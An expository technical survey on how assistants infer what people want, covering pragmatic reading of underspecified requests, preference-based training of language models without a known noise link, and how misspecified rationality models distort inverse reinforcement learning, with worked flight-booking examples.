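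They then tested the robots on demonstrations from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for themselves, while others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn that person's points as well. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

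One reason is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was better for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore have also departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

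Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour much better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. Translated into flights, it concerns nine users:

| | "The cheapest, however slow" | "The cheapest" | "The cheapest, unless it's much slower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't mind a slow flight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Would mind | 0 | 2 | 4 |

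One assistant has an accurate model of how often each kind of user says each sentence, and starts from even odds on which kind it is dealing with. When a user says "the cheapest", it assigns a 50% chance that the user would mind. A second assistant also starts from even odds, but it overestimates how often users who would mind leave out the caveat, putting it at two thirds of the time instead of one third. It arrives at 67%, the true share among these nine users. Six of the nine would mind, so even odds are too low, and the second assistant's error about words happens to offset this. With the correct starting odds, the first assistant would arrive at 67% and the second at 80%. An accurate model of how people talk is therefore only safe when combined with an accurate view of what they are likely to want.

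Sumers and colleagues see their results as a partial answer to Milli and Dragan, since a listener can infer how a speaker is choosing her words instead of assuming it. This worked because instructions and descriptions look different, but a listener can't tell from the form of "the cheapest" how much thought went into it. *(RSA)^2* (2025) shows a similar trade-off in figurative language. It adds the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony, to the Rational Speech Acts model. On figurative remarks, the best version gave the intended meaning a probability of 0.85, compared with at most 0.76 for the ordinary model. On literal remarks, it gave the correct meaning only 0.77, while the ordinary model gave it 0.95.

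### Adding actions to words

An assistant that can see what a person is doing needs to guess less about how she chooses her words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) models a person who has a goal, plans what she and a robot should each do, and then mentions only a few important steps of the plan because long sentences take effort. The plan follows the Boltzmann formula with an uncertain β, and a language model supplies the probability of each sentence given the steps that sentence mentions.

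In one problem, the person has put three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot should fetch three of each. In another, she asks for a red key when there are three, and the direction she is walking in shows which one she needs. The researchers wrote 30 problems with keys and doors and 25 with household tasks. They also asked 100 people to judge the first kind:

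| Method, on the problems with keys and doors | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The full method's conclusions also correlated closely with the human judges' average ratings (0.93 for goals). The problems were small enough for the method to evaluate every possible goal, and the researchers chose the instructions themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often real requests are this easy to complete from context. GPT-4V's score also doesn't indicate how well current models would do.

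Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that learns while it helps should learn only from what the person does and says. The person's plan includes the assistant's actions, so the assistant could wrongly treat those actions as evidence about the plan. An assistant that had been standing still would then conclude that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

### How language models fill the gaps

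Assistants built on language models usually have no explicit model of the speaker, but they fill in what people leave out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions for building with coloured blocks, some of which omitted a colour or a number. For example, "stack three blue blocks" was followed by "then stack two blocks", which most naturally means two blue blocks. With a speaker for whom the natural reading was always right, GPT 5.1 adopted it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%, without being given any examples.

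A second speaker was careless. In eight of her twelve incomplete instructions, the natural reading was wrong. After each attempt the models were shown what she had meant, so they could learn how far to trust her omissions, which amounts to estimating her α and c. Their confidence ratings reflected the difference between the two speakers, but they mostly failed to act on it when they could ask a clarifying question. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a question lost 5, so asking was better whenever the chance of a mistake was above 25%. The best policy was to ask the careless speaker about every incomplete instruction and never to ask the other. Some models asked both speakers too often, and others guessed when they should have asked. Ordinary users rarely tell an assistant what they meant after every command, so the assistant would have even less to learn from.

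It is harder to observe what people leave out of real requests, but they sometimes reveal it by rewording them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches the literature and writes a report. They compared the first and last versions of 203 requests that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version contained information missing from the first. Among these 176, the first version lacked the scope of the question, such as a period or place, in 45% of cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison, in 33%. The comparison covers only reworded requests, so these figures don't show how often requests in general are incomplete.

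Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Removing the scope or the precise terms made the reports meet the original need significantly less well in most tests. Removing preferences usually did less harm. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly, so checking the references wouldn't show a user that a report had answered a different question. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their searches contained fewer words from the request and more that came neither from it nor from anything they had read, which suggests that they filled the gaps from their training. In the terms of the Rational Speech Acts model, the agents used their own P(w), rather than the user's, to supply what the request left out.

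In three of four comparisons, agents that noticed a gap and stated an assumption did worse than agents that didn't notice one. This doesn't necessarily mean stating assumptions is harmful, since the agents may have noticed only the larger gaps.

Training assistants on artificially incomplete requests also requires a theory of what people omit. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, made such requests by deleting details from full descriptions of images, and were more likely to delete the more important ones. A speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model would do roughly the opposite and leave out what the listener could guess or what hardly matters. Deleting important details gives an assistant more practice at recovering them, but an assistant that took the deletions as typical of users would infer too little from what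 users omit.

Some omissions leave little doubt about what the user wants, because almost everyone would want the same thing. Someone who says "delete old documents to free up space" doesn't mean the only copies of her current projects. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements of this kind, which the models could discover by exploring the simulated environment. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of cases. The researchers kept only requests that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often assistants succeed in everyday use. Two experts also had to agree that users would generally share each requirement. The test therefore measures knowledge of common expectations, and an assistant could pass it without distinguishing one user's preferences from another's.

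Language models could also supply the missing model of the speaker. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025), a language model's interpretations of remarks about prices matched people's better when the researchers used its probabilities in the Rational Speech Acts formulas than when they asked it directly. The match was closer still when the language model supplied only the prior probabilities, and not the probability that a speaker would use each phrase. Similarly, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were better at judging whether a remark suits its context than at producing a suitable one. Such a system may therefore be worst at predicting what a user would have said if she had wanted something else, and any inference from what she didn't say depends on that prediction.

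People also differ in how much they read into words. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analysed 1,056 responses to stories in which someone states the obvious. In one, a man says that he saw Mary leaving a restaurant and adds, "She ate there!" A listener might infer that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. Readers drew this kind of inference in 50% of the responses, didn't in 43.3%, and considered but rejected it in the rest. The rate of drawing it ranged from 15% for one story to 71% for another, and people with higher scores on a reasoning test drew it more often. These are differences between listeners, but a speaker chooses her words for the listener she imagines, so a user who expects her assistant to notice what she leaves out will speak differently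 from one who expects it to take her at her word, even if they want the same flight.

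## Training language models on comparisons when the noise is unknown

Developers usually train an assistant on other people's choices between pairs of responses before users give it any commands, and they interpret those choices with a logit model. Recent research shows that, under certain conditions, they could train the assistant without knowing the link function, because training doesn't require the full reward function.

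### Where the logit enters

Zeng and colleagues describe the standard process. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses, which produces the reference model. The reference model writes pairs of responses, and annotators choose one response from each pair. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). They fit it by maximizing the likelihood of the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, with β fixed at 1.

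In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with high scores. The scores are reliable only for responses similar to those the annotators saw, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. Here π is the new model's probability of giving a response and π_ref is the reference model's. The best policy is then

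π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference model gives each half the time. If annotators prefer A 70% of the time, A should score 0.85 higher, and with τ at 0.5 the trained model gives it 84% of the time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around. Taking logarithms gives

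r(x,y) = τ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ ln Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log ratios and adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it still assumes the logit link.

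Many later methods change other parts of DPO. SimPO, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it in their survey, drops the reference model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one because DPO tends to overfit when annotators always choose the same response, which under the logit link implies an infinite difference in reward. These methods still fix the loss function in advance and don't estimate the link from the data.

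### Why the ranking is not enough

The link matters because a language model chooses its responses at random. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing gambles, which requires knowing how much better one response is than another. The link would matter little if developers only wanted the best response to each prompt, because any increasing link with F(0) = 0.5 ranks two responses the same way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that unlimited comparisons determine the best policy when the link is a known logit and annotators see everything relevant.

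Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that this can fail when the link is unknown, even if there are only two candidates. In their example, people prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. Two links fit these percentages, the logit and a straight line that becomes less steep when the difference in reward exceeds 0.3.

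| | Logit | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the best outcome | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of the middle outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of the worst outcome | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Average reward of a gamble with a 61% chance of the best and a 39% chance of the worst | −0.024 | 0.005 |

A machine choosing between the gamble and the middle outcome should take the middle outcome if the link is the logit, and the gamble if it is the bent line. (The paper has the gamble's two probabilities reversed.) The wrong choice here is only slightly worse than the right one, because the two links are so similar.

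A more unusual link can cause larger errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose annotators form a first impression of each pair that is worth 1.5 units of reward and equally likely to favour either response, and that the rest of their noise is small. If one response is better by 1 unit, that advantage rarely outweighs an unfavourable first impression, so annotators choose the better response only 56% of the time. If it is better by 2 units, they choose it 94% of the time. An analyst who assumed a logit would infer that the second difference is more than 11 times the first.

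Now suppose a developer trains a model on two equally common prompts. Each has two possible responses, which the reference model gives equally often, and the developer limits the average KL divergence to 0.22.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in reward | 1 | 2 |
| Annotators choose the better response | 56% | 94% |
| The best policy gives it | 73% | 88% |
| The policy inferred with a logit gives it | 56% | 93% |

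The logit policy uses nearly all of the permitted divergence on the second prompt, and its improvement over the reference model is about 8% smaller than the best policy's.

### A policy without a reward function

Kallus shows how to find the best policy without knowing the link. He maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the divergence from the reference model. If the limit is tight enough to matter, the best policy has the same form as before, for some τ that depends on the limit and on the scale of the rewards. Write h(x,y) for ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] under the best policy. Since Z(x) cancels,

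r(x,A) − r(x,B) = τ[h(x,A) − h(x,B)].

Annotators choose A with probability F(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where F is unknown. Substituting gives

P(A over B) = F(τ[h(x,A) − h(x,B)]) = G(h(x,A) − h(x,B)),

with G(t) = F(τt). Because F could be any increasing function, so could G, and the unknown τ becomes part of it. The choice probability thus depends on the prompt and the responses only through h(x,A) − h(x,B). This is a single-index model like the one Klein and Spady estimated in 1993, except that the index comes from a whole policy and not from a few coefficients. Kallus proves the result for a broad family of divergences, of which KL is one.

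The developer doesn't need to know τ. If the comparisons reveal the index up to a positive multiple, the developer can work out the best policy, because only one multiple makes the average divergence equal to the limit. Finding that multiple takes a sample of prompts but no further comparisons. In the example with two prompts, the developer only needs to learn that the second difference in reward is twice the first. The best policy gives the better responses 73% and 88% of the time whether the differences are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200. Econometricians usually want the coefficients themselves, so they need stricter conditions than a developer who only wants the policy.

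The argument still relies on three assumptions. First, the set of policies that training can reach must include the best one. Otherwise each fitting method approximates the best policy differently, and Kallus doesn't guarantee that any of the approximations is close. Second, there must be a single reward function, with disagreement between annotators treated as noise. Third, the link must be the same for every prompt and every pair of responses. If annotators compare medical answers more carefully than poems, no single function G describes their choices.

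### Why a third response helps

The comparisons must also be informative enough to determine the index up to scale. Because G could be any increasing function, two indices that order all pairs the same way can fit the data equally well. Kallus's identification condition rules this out by requiring that if the true index is a non-decreasing function of a candidate policy's index, the two are proportional.

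This condition can fail when each prompt has only two possible responses. In the example above, we can infer from the 56% and the 94% only that the second difference is larger. But suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators prefer A to B 56% of the time, B to C 56% of the time and A to C 94% of the time. For any strictly increasing link, the equal percentages mean that A is better than B by exactly as much as B is better than C. The difference between A and C is twice as large, so 94% corresponds to twice the difference that 56% does. These percentages also rule out the logit, under which annotators would prefer A to C only 62% of the time.

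Suppose the true index is m(t) whenever a candidate's index is t. For any three responses, the difference between the first and third is the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third, so m(u + v) must equal m(u) + m(v). Among non-decreasing functions, only straight lines through zero satisfy this over a whole interval. Kallus proves that his condition holds if the prompts supply enough different triples of responses, including some with very small differences. Deriving the logit from Luce's axiom also required a third option, but the link was determined by the axiom rather than by the data, as it is here.

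The theorem assumes unlimited data. Real annotators may compare only one pair of responses per prompt, and the method then relies on the language model to generalise from one prompt to similar ones.

### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus develops three methods, each based on an earlier estimator from econometrics. One of them, profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO), follows Cosslett. For each candidate policy, it finds the increasing link that makes the annotators' choices most likely, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. An algorithm can easily find the link by sorting the comparisons by their index and averaging neighbouring results that are out of order. It is harder to find the best policy, because the likelihood can change abruptly as the policy changes. Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the best policy as the data grow, but does not establish how quickly.

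Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. It estimates how often annotators choose the first response at each value of the index, by averaging over comparisons with similar values, and uses this estimate as the link. Errors in the estimated link affect the policy only through their squares and products, so a moderately accurate estimate is good enough. However, the estimated link may slope downwards, so an index and its negative fit the comparisons equally well, and a policy based on the negative would favour the worst responses. Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planners create the same ambiguity. Kallus resolves it by assuming that annotators tend to choose the better response, and reverses the index if it is negatively correlated with their choices.

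Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and doesn't estimate a link. It pairs a comparison that the first response won with one that the first response lost, and checks whether the index is higher for the win. It chooses the policy that gets the most pairs right. RSPO's guarantee is weaker than OSPO's. In one case with a flexible set of policies, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO. Counting correct pairs gives no gradient for training a language model, so in practice Kallus replaces the count with a smooth logistic loss. This produces a version of DPO that scores two comparisons together, and his theorem about RSPO doesn't directly cover it.

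### Simulated annotators

Kallus tested the methods with the kind of noise in the example above, in which a first impression favours one of the two responses. He varied the strength of that impression from 0, where the link is a logit, to 1.5. In the first experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers with ten possible responses, and a small neural network determined the rewards. He trained each method on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times.

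All the methods did well when the link was a logit. As the first impressions got stronger, the average rewards from DPO and RSPO fell. RSPO's fell because of its logistic loss, though it was more robust than DPO to small departures from the logit. PSPO did less well than the others when the logit was correct, but its results hardly depended on the link. OSPO did best throughout.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 5,000 prompts. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, another language model scored them, and Kallus simulated annotators' choices from the difference in scores. DPO again got worse as the link moved further from the logit, and the other methods were affected less. But PSPO and OSPO were less stable than in the first experiment. RSPO, the most similar to DPO, was the most stable of the three.

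The second experiment is weak evidence, as Kallus acknowledges. He used only about 400 of the comparisons in each training run, evaluated the results on 64 prompts, and repeated the experiment four times. The scoring model also defined the true reward, so no human judgements were involved. Neither experiment indicates how far real annotators' choices depart from a logit, or therefore how much DPO loses in practice.

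### When only the signs are known

If annotators are more careful with some prompts than with others, a developer might assume only that the median of the noise is zero for every comparison. The maximum score estimator works under this assumption, but it provides much less for language models, because the developer can infer only which response is better, whether the majority is 56% or 94%. A tiny difference that is easy to see might produce a larger majority than a large difference that is hard to judge.

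In the flight example, the signs determined the value of an hour if the savings varied enough, because utility was a weighted sum of money and time. A language model's policy isn't limited to such a simple form. One can stretch or shrink the index in part of its range without changing any sign, which gives a different policy that fits equally well. In the example with two prompts, a policy that gives the better responses 88% and 73% of the time has the right signs but concentrates on the wrong prompt.

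Kallus still sees some practical value in matching the signs, because the trained model would at least maximise some reward function that ranks each pair of responses correctly. DPO minimises a smooth logistic version of the count of wrong predictions that the maximum score estimator uses.

### Comparing whole policies

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) also uses signs, but to choose the direction of each policy update. Its algorithm changes all the parameters of the current policy slightly in a random direction. The old and new policies each act in the environment, and evaluators compare the results. If most of them prefer the new policy's results, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. The comparisons only have to show which policy has the higher average reward, and on average the algorithm's steps increase that reward. Zhang and Ying assume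 that the link is symmetric, strictly increasing and the same for every comparison, but otherwise unknown.

This may seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose example shows that comparisons may not reveal which of two policies is better. If evaluators compare one result of the gamble with the middle outcome, they prefer the gamble's result 50.5% of the time under either link (0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2). A majority vote would therefore choose the gamble, which is wrong if the link is the logit.

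Zhang and Ying avoid this by having evaluators compare batches of results. They assume that an evaluator responds to the average reward of each batch, which approaches the policy's average reward as the batch grows. With large batches and a logit link, evaluators would prefer the gamble only 49.4% of the time, so a large enough vote would correctly reject it. But evaluators then have to weigh a few very bad results against many good ones, which requires the information about the size of differences that comparisons of single results lacked. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches.

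They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots with simulated evaluators, using one comparison between two runs in each round. The evaluators' link was either the logit or a straight line between 0 and 1, while the other methods in the table always assumed a logit. "Size and sign" is an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that uses the link to estimate how much better the new policy is. The figures are average returns, and higher is better.

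| Method | HalfCheetah, logit | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logit | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO, with new comparisons each round | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Size and sign | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign only (Sign-SZPO) | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear link, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while the earlier algorithm lost nearly 400 on one and 250 on the other. But the choice of algorithm mattered much more than the link. The earlier algorithm did far better with the wrong link than DPO did with the right one. The method with a separate reward model ended up worse than it started, even with the right link, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

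It is unclear whether Sign-SZPO would work for language models. The policies in these tests were small neural networks, and the theoretical guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Each round also needs new comparisons, whereas Kallus's methods can learn from a fixed collection. Even with enough rounds, the algorithm is only guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes would barely improve, which may not be the best policy.

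## How a wrong model of rationality distorts the inferred goal

Most reward inference assumes a particular model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. In earlier examples, wrong choice sets, wrong links and wrong guesses about how carefully people speak all caused errors. It matters a great deal whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences.

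Some errors from wrong assumptions shrink as data accumulate. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) inferred rewards from a simulated person who was still learning. Errors from a wrong assumption about the prior were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations. But converting her choice probabilities into values with the wrong noise distribution caused an error even when the researchers used the exact probabilities, so more data would not have removed it.

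### Where maximum likelihood ends up

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Write p for the true probability of a choice and q for the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over unlimited data,

average of ln q = average of ln p − average of ln(p/q).

The average of ln p, where p is the actual probability of the person's behaviour, does not depend on the model's parameters. The average of ln(p/q), where q is the probability the model predicts, is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. As data accumulate, maximum likelihood therefore converges to the parameters that minimise this divergence. Lecture notes from Stanford give this derivation and cite White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the exact conditions. In a review of White's later book on the subject, the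 statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that when the model is wrong, the most one can ask for is convergence to the best approximation to the truth. More data bring the estimate closer to that approximation, which may be far from what the person wants.

The best approximation can even fit the data perfectly. Suppose the user in the flight example says "cheaper" out of habit in 20% of her orders, regardless of the flights, and otherwise follows a logit rule. She orders the cheaper flight 30% of the time at a $10 saving, so she must choose it 12.5% of the time when following the rule (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). She orders it 90% of the time at a $30 saving, so she must choose it 87.5% of the time when following the rule. Those two figures are equally far from 50%, so she is indifferent at a $20 saving, which means she values her hour at $20.

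A logit model with no habit term fits the same orders exactly, with zero divergence, but estimates the value of the hour at $15.57. No test of fit can reveal the error, and more orders at these two savings would only make the assistant more certain of $15.57. If tomorrow's cheaper flight saves $18, the assistant will book it, although the faster flight would be $2 better for her.

The size of the error depends on which flights the assistant has seen her choose between. A plain logit fits each of these pairs perfectly:

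| Savings observed | She orders the cheaper flight | Inferred value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $10 | 24% and 30% | $24.12 |
| $5 and $40 | 24% and 98% | $12.62 |
| $10 and $30 | 30% and 90% | $15.57 |
| $30 and $40 | 90% and 98% | $18.57 |

The habit distorts the inferred goal least when the savings are large, because she would order the cheaper flight anyway. When the savings are small, most of her orders for the cheaper flight come from habit.

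With three or more different savings amounts, the assistant could discover that a plain logit doesn't fit, but this takes a lot of data. If savings of $10, $20 and $30 are equally common, the estimate converges to $16.29 and the predictions are wrong by at most 3.4 percentage points. After 1,000 orders, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about $15.30 to $17.30. That interval excludes the true value, but a standard test of fit would still fail to detect the problem more than half the time.

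*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows the same kind of convergence in competitive games, where it estimates the players' rewards and rationality together. When the researchers left out one of the five reward features, the errors still shrank as the sample grew. But the researchers measured the reward error against the closest approximation possible without that feature. The result is encouraging for predicting how the players behave, but it doesn't show that the method recovers what they want.

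Estimates can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated language models' preferences and decision flaws from their answers to a set of questions, then used these estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several economic games. In every game, the language models earned more money for themselves than predicted. Their preferences may have been different in the games, or their decision flaws may have been.

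When several explanations fit equally well, a small error in the model can also change which one Bayesian inference favors. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper in economic theory, gives an example in which an agent can blame either herself or her circumstances. After *n* observations, the parameters that remain plausible are roughly those whose divergence from the truth is below 1/*n*. If the divergence grows with the square of a parameter's distance from its best value, the plausible range is about *n*^(−1/2) wide, or 0.01 after 10,000 observations. If it grows with the fourth power, the range is about *n*^(−1/4) wide, or 0.1. Beliefs tend to concentrate on the explanation that leaves more parameters plausible. In the example, an arbitrarily small error in the agent's model changes the growth from a fourth power to a square. The best-fitting parameters stay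 the same, but her long-run beliefs switch from one explanation to the other.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a more accurate model of people doesn't guarantee a more accurate inferred reward in general, but does under an extra condition.

The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, some true model differs from the assumed one by as little as one likes, for every reward and in every state, yet makes the inferred reward badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Each demonstrated action is the one the true model makes most likely, so the error isn't caused by unlucky data.

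In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she likes low or high numbers. She picks 0.9, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that she likes high ones. But suppose that people who like low numbers are a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number within a certain interval around 0.9, and that this interval is a trillionth wide. They still land in it less than once in a thousand picks, so the Boltzmann model describes them almost perfectly. Yet a pick inside that interval is overwhelming evidence that the person likes low numbers.

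This true model is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because its quirk sits exactly where the data happen to be. Their positive theorem rules out such quirks by assuming "strong log-concavity". The logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. Then

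expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and what the assumed model predicts for her true reward. Since the bound is on the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the guaranteed error.

The user's habit breaks this condition. The more an hour of her time is worth, the less often she orders the cheaper flight, but the probability never falls below 20%. Its logarithm therefore curves upwards as it levels off. Naming the wrong flight in 5% of orders has the same effect. The guarantee therefore does not cover some ordinary errors, as well as contrived ones.

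Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that particular biases can cause. If a person discounts the future by δ′ and the observer assumes δ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |δ − δ′| / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ′)].

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 20. In the flight example, the habit causes a divergence of only about 0.05, which shifts the value of an hour by $4.43. By the formula, a smaller bias has a smaller maximum effect, but the maximum is too high to be reassuring.

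Their experiments were more encouraging, because in every test a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, simulated people could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and they had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated that chance and others undervalued the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, the position of the landing pad had to be inferred from simulated players who either misjudged their engines or were still learning to play.

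Ten people then played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player into this imitation, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. However, the only unknown was a single number, and the model moved straight towards a known answer. In practice, researchers don't know the correct model of human behaviour, so their progress may be less direct.

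### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the assumed model of rationality are harmless when the data are unlimited and the reward can be any function. They counted an error as harmless by one standard if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and by a second if it ranks all policies in the same order. The second standard matters for a machine that can't reach the best policy, or that chooses at random, as language models do.

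| Assumed model | True behaviour that still gives the right best policies | True behaviour that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only what the model assumes | None, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any in which the best actions are the most frequent and every action has some chance | Boltzmann with any β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Maximum entropy with any weight on randomness |

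For single choices, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are the same. In sequences, only the maximum-entropy person takes her own future randomness into account.

The user with the habit orders the cheaper flight more than half the time when it saves over $17.37, but that flight is better for her only when it saves over $20. A logit model that treats each saving separately would therefore identify the better flight at savings of $10 and $30. At $18, it would wrongly infer that the cheaper flight is better, because she orders it 52% of the time.

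An experiment with language models shows that the result of training can depend heavily on which option annotators choose most often. Horter and colleagues also varied how often their simulated annotators preferred the biased response. With β fixed at 1, the trained model gave the correct response 47.9% of the time when the annotators' choices split evenly, but only 1.8% when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one. The figure was still 1.8% at five to one, so nearly all of the drop came from the biased response winning a clear majority.

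The effect of a wrong β depends on what the assistant already knows. If it knows none of the user's values in advance and assumes a β five times too high, every difference in value it infers is a fifth of the true size. The ranking stays the same, which is why a wrong β appears harmless in the table. In the earlier example, the assistant already knew what a dollar saved was worth, so it couldn't shrink that value with the others. It had to explain the hurried user's behaviour by changing the value of her hour, which it misjudged by several dollars. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that a wrong β merely rescales the reward, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the limits the method allows.

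*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the demonstrator's rationality, β, in grid worlds, with behavior ranging from random to optimal. When demonstrations were scarce, its method worked best if the assumed β was lower than the true one. A lower β gives each demonstration less weight, which guards against overconfidence. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality also seemed safer than overestimating it.

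### Discount factors and transitions

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that, under the standard models, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can keep the inferred reward from having exactly the right best policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, though they had earlier supposed it would.

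"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. It proves that a model with the wrong discount factor, however small the error, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The theorem covers almost any environment in which actions affect what happens next.

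The airline example shows why. The traveller books the dearer flight 69% of the time, which means its long-run value is $8 higher. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 per trip and the assistant assumes 0.89. All the reward functions below fit her choices equally well under that assumption:

| Value of having status, per trip | Immediate reward from the dearer flight, compared with the cheap one | Its long-run advantage if δ = 0.89 | Its long-run advantage if δ = 0.9 |
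|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| $20 | −$9.80 | $8 | $8.20 |
| −$1,000 | $898 | $8 | −$2 |

If an assistant settled on the last explanation and someone then corrected its discount factor, it would conclude that she should always take the cheap flight. The two large amounts in that row almost cancel, so a tiny change in the discount factor reverses the result. A slight error about how often the more expensive flight earns status can also reverse it.

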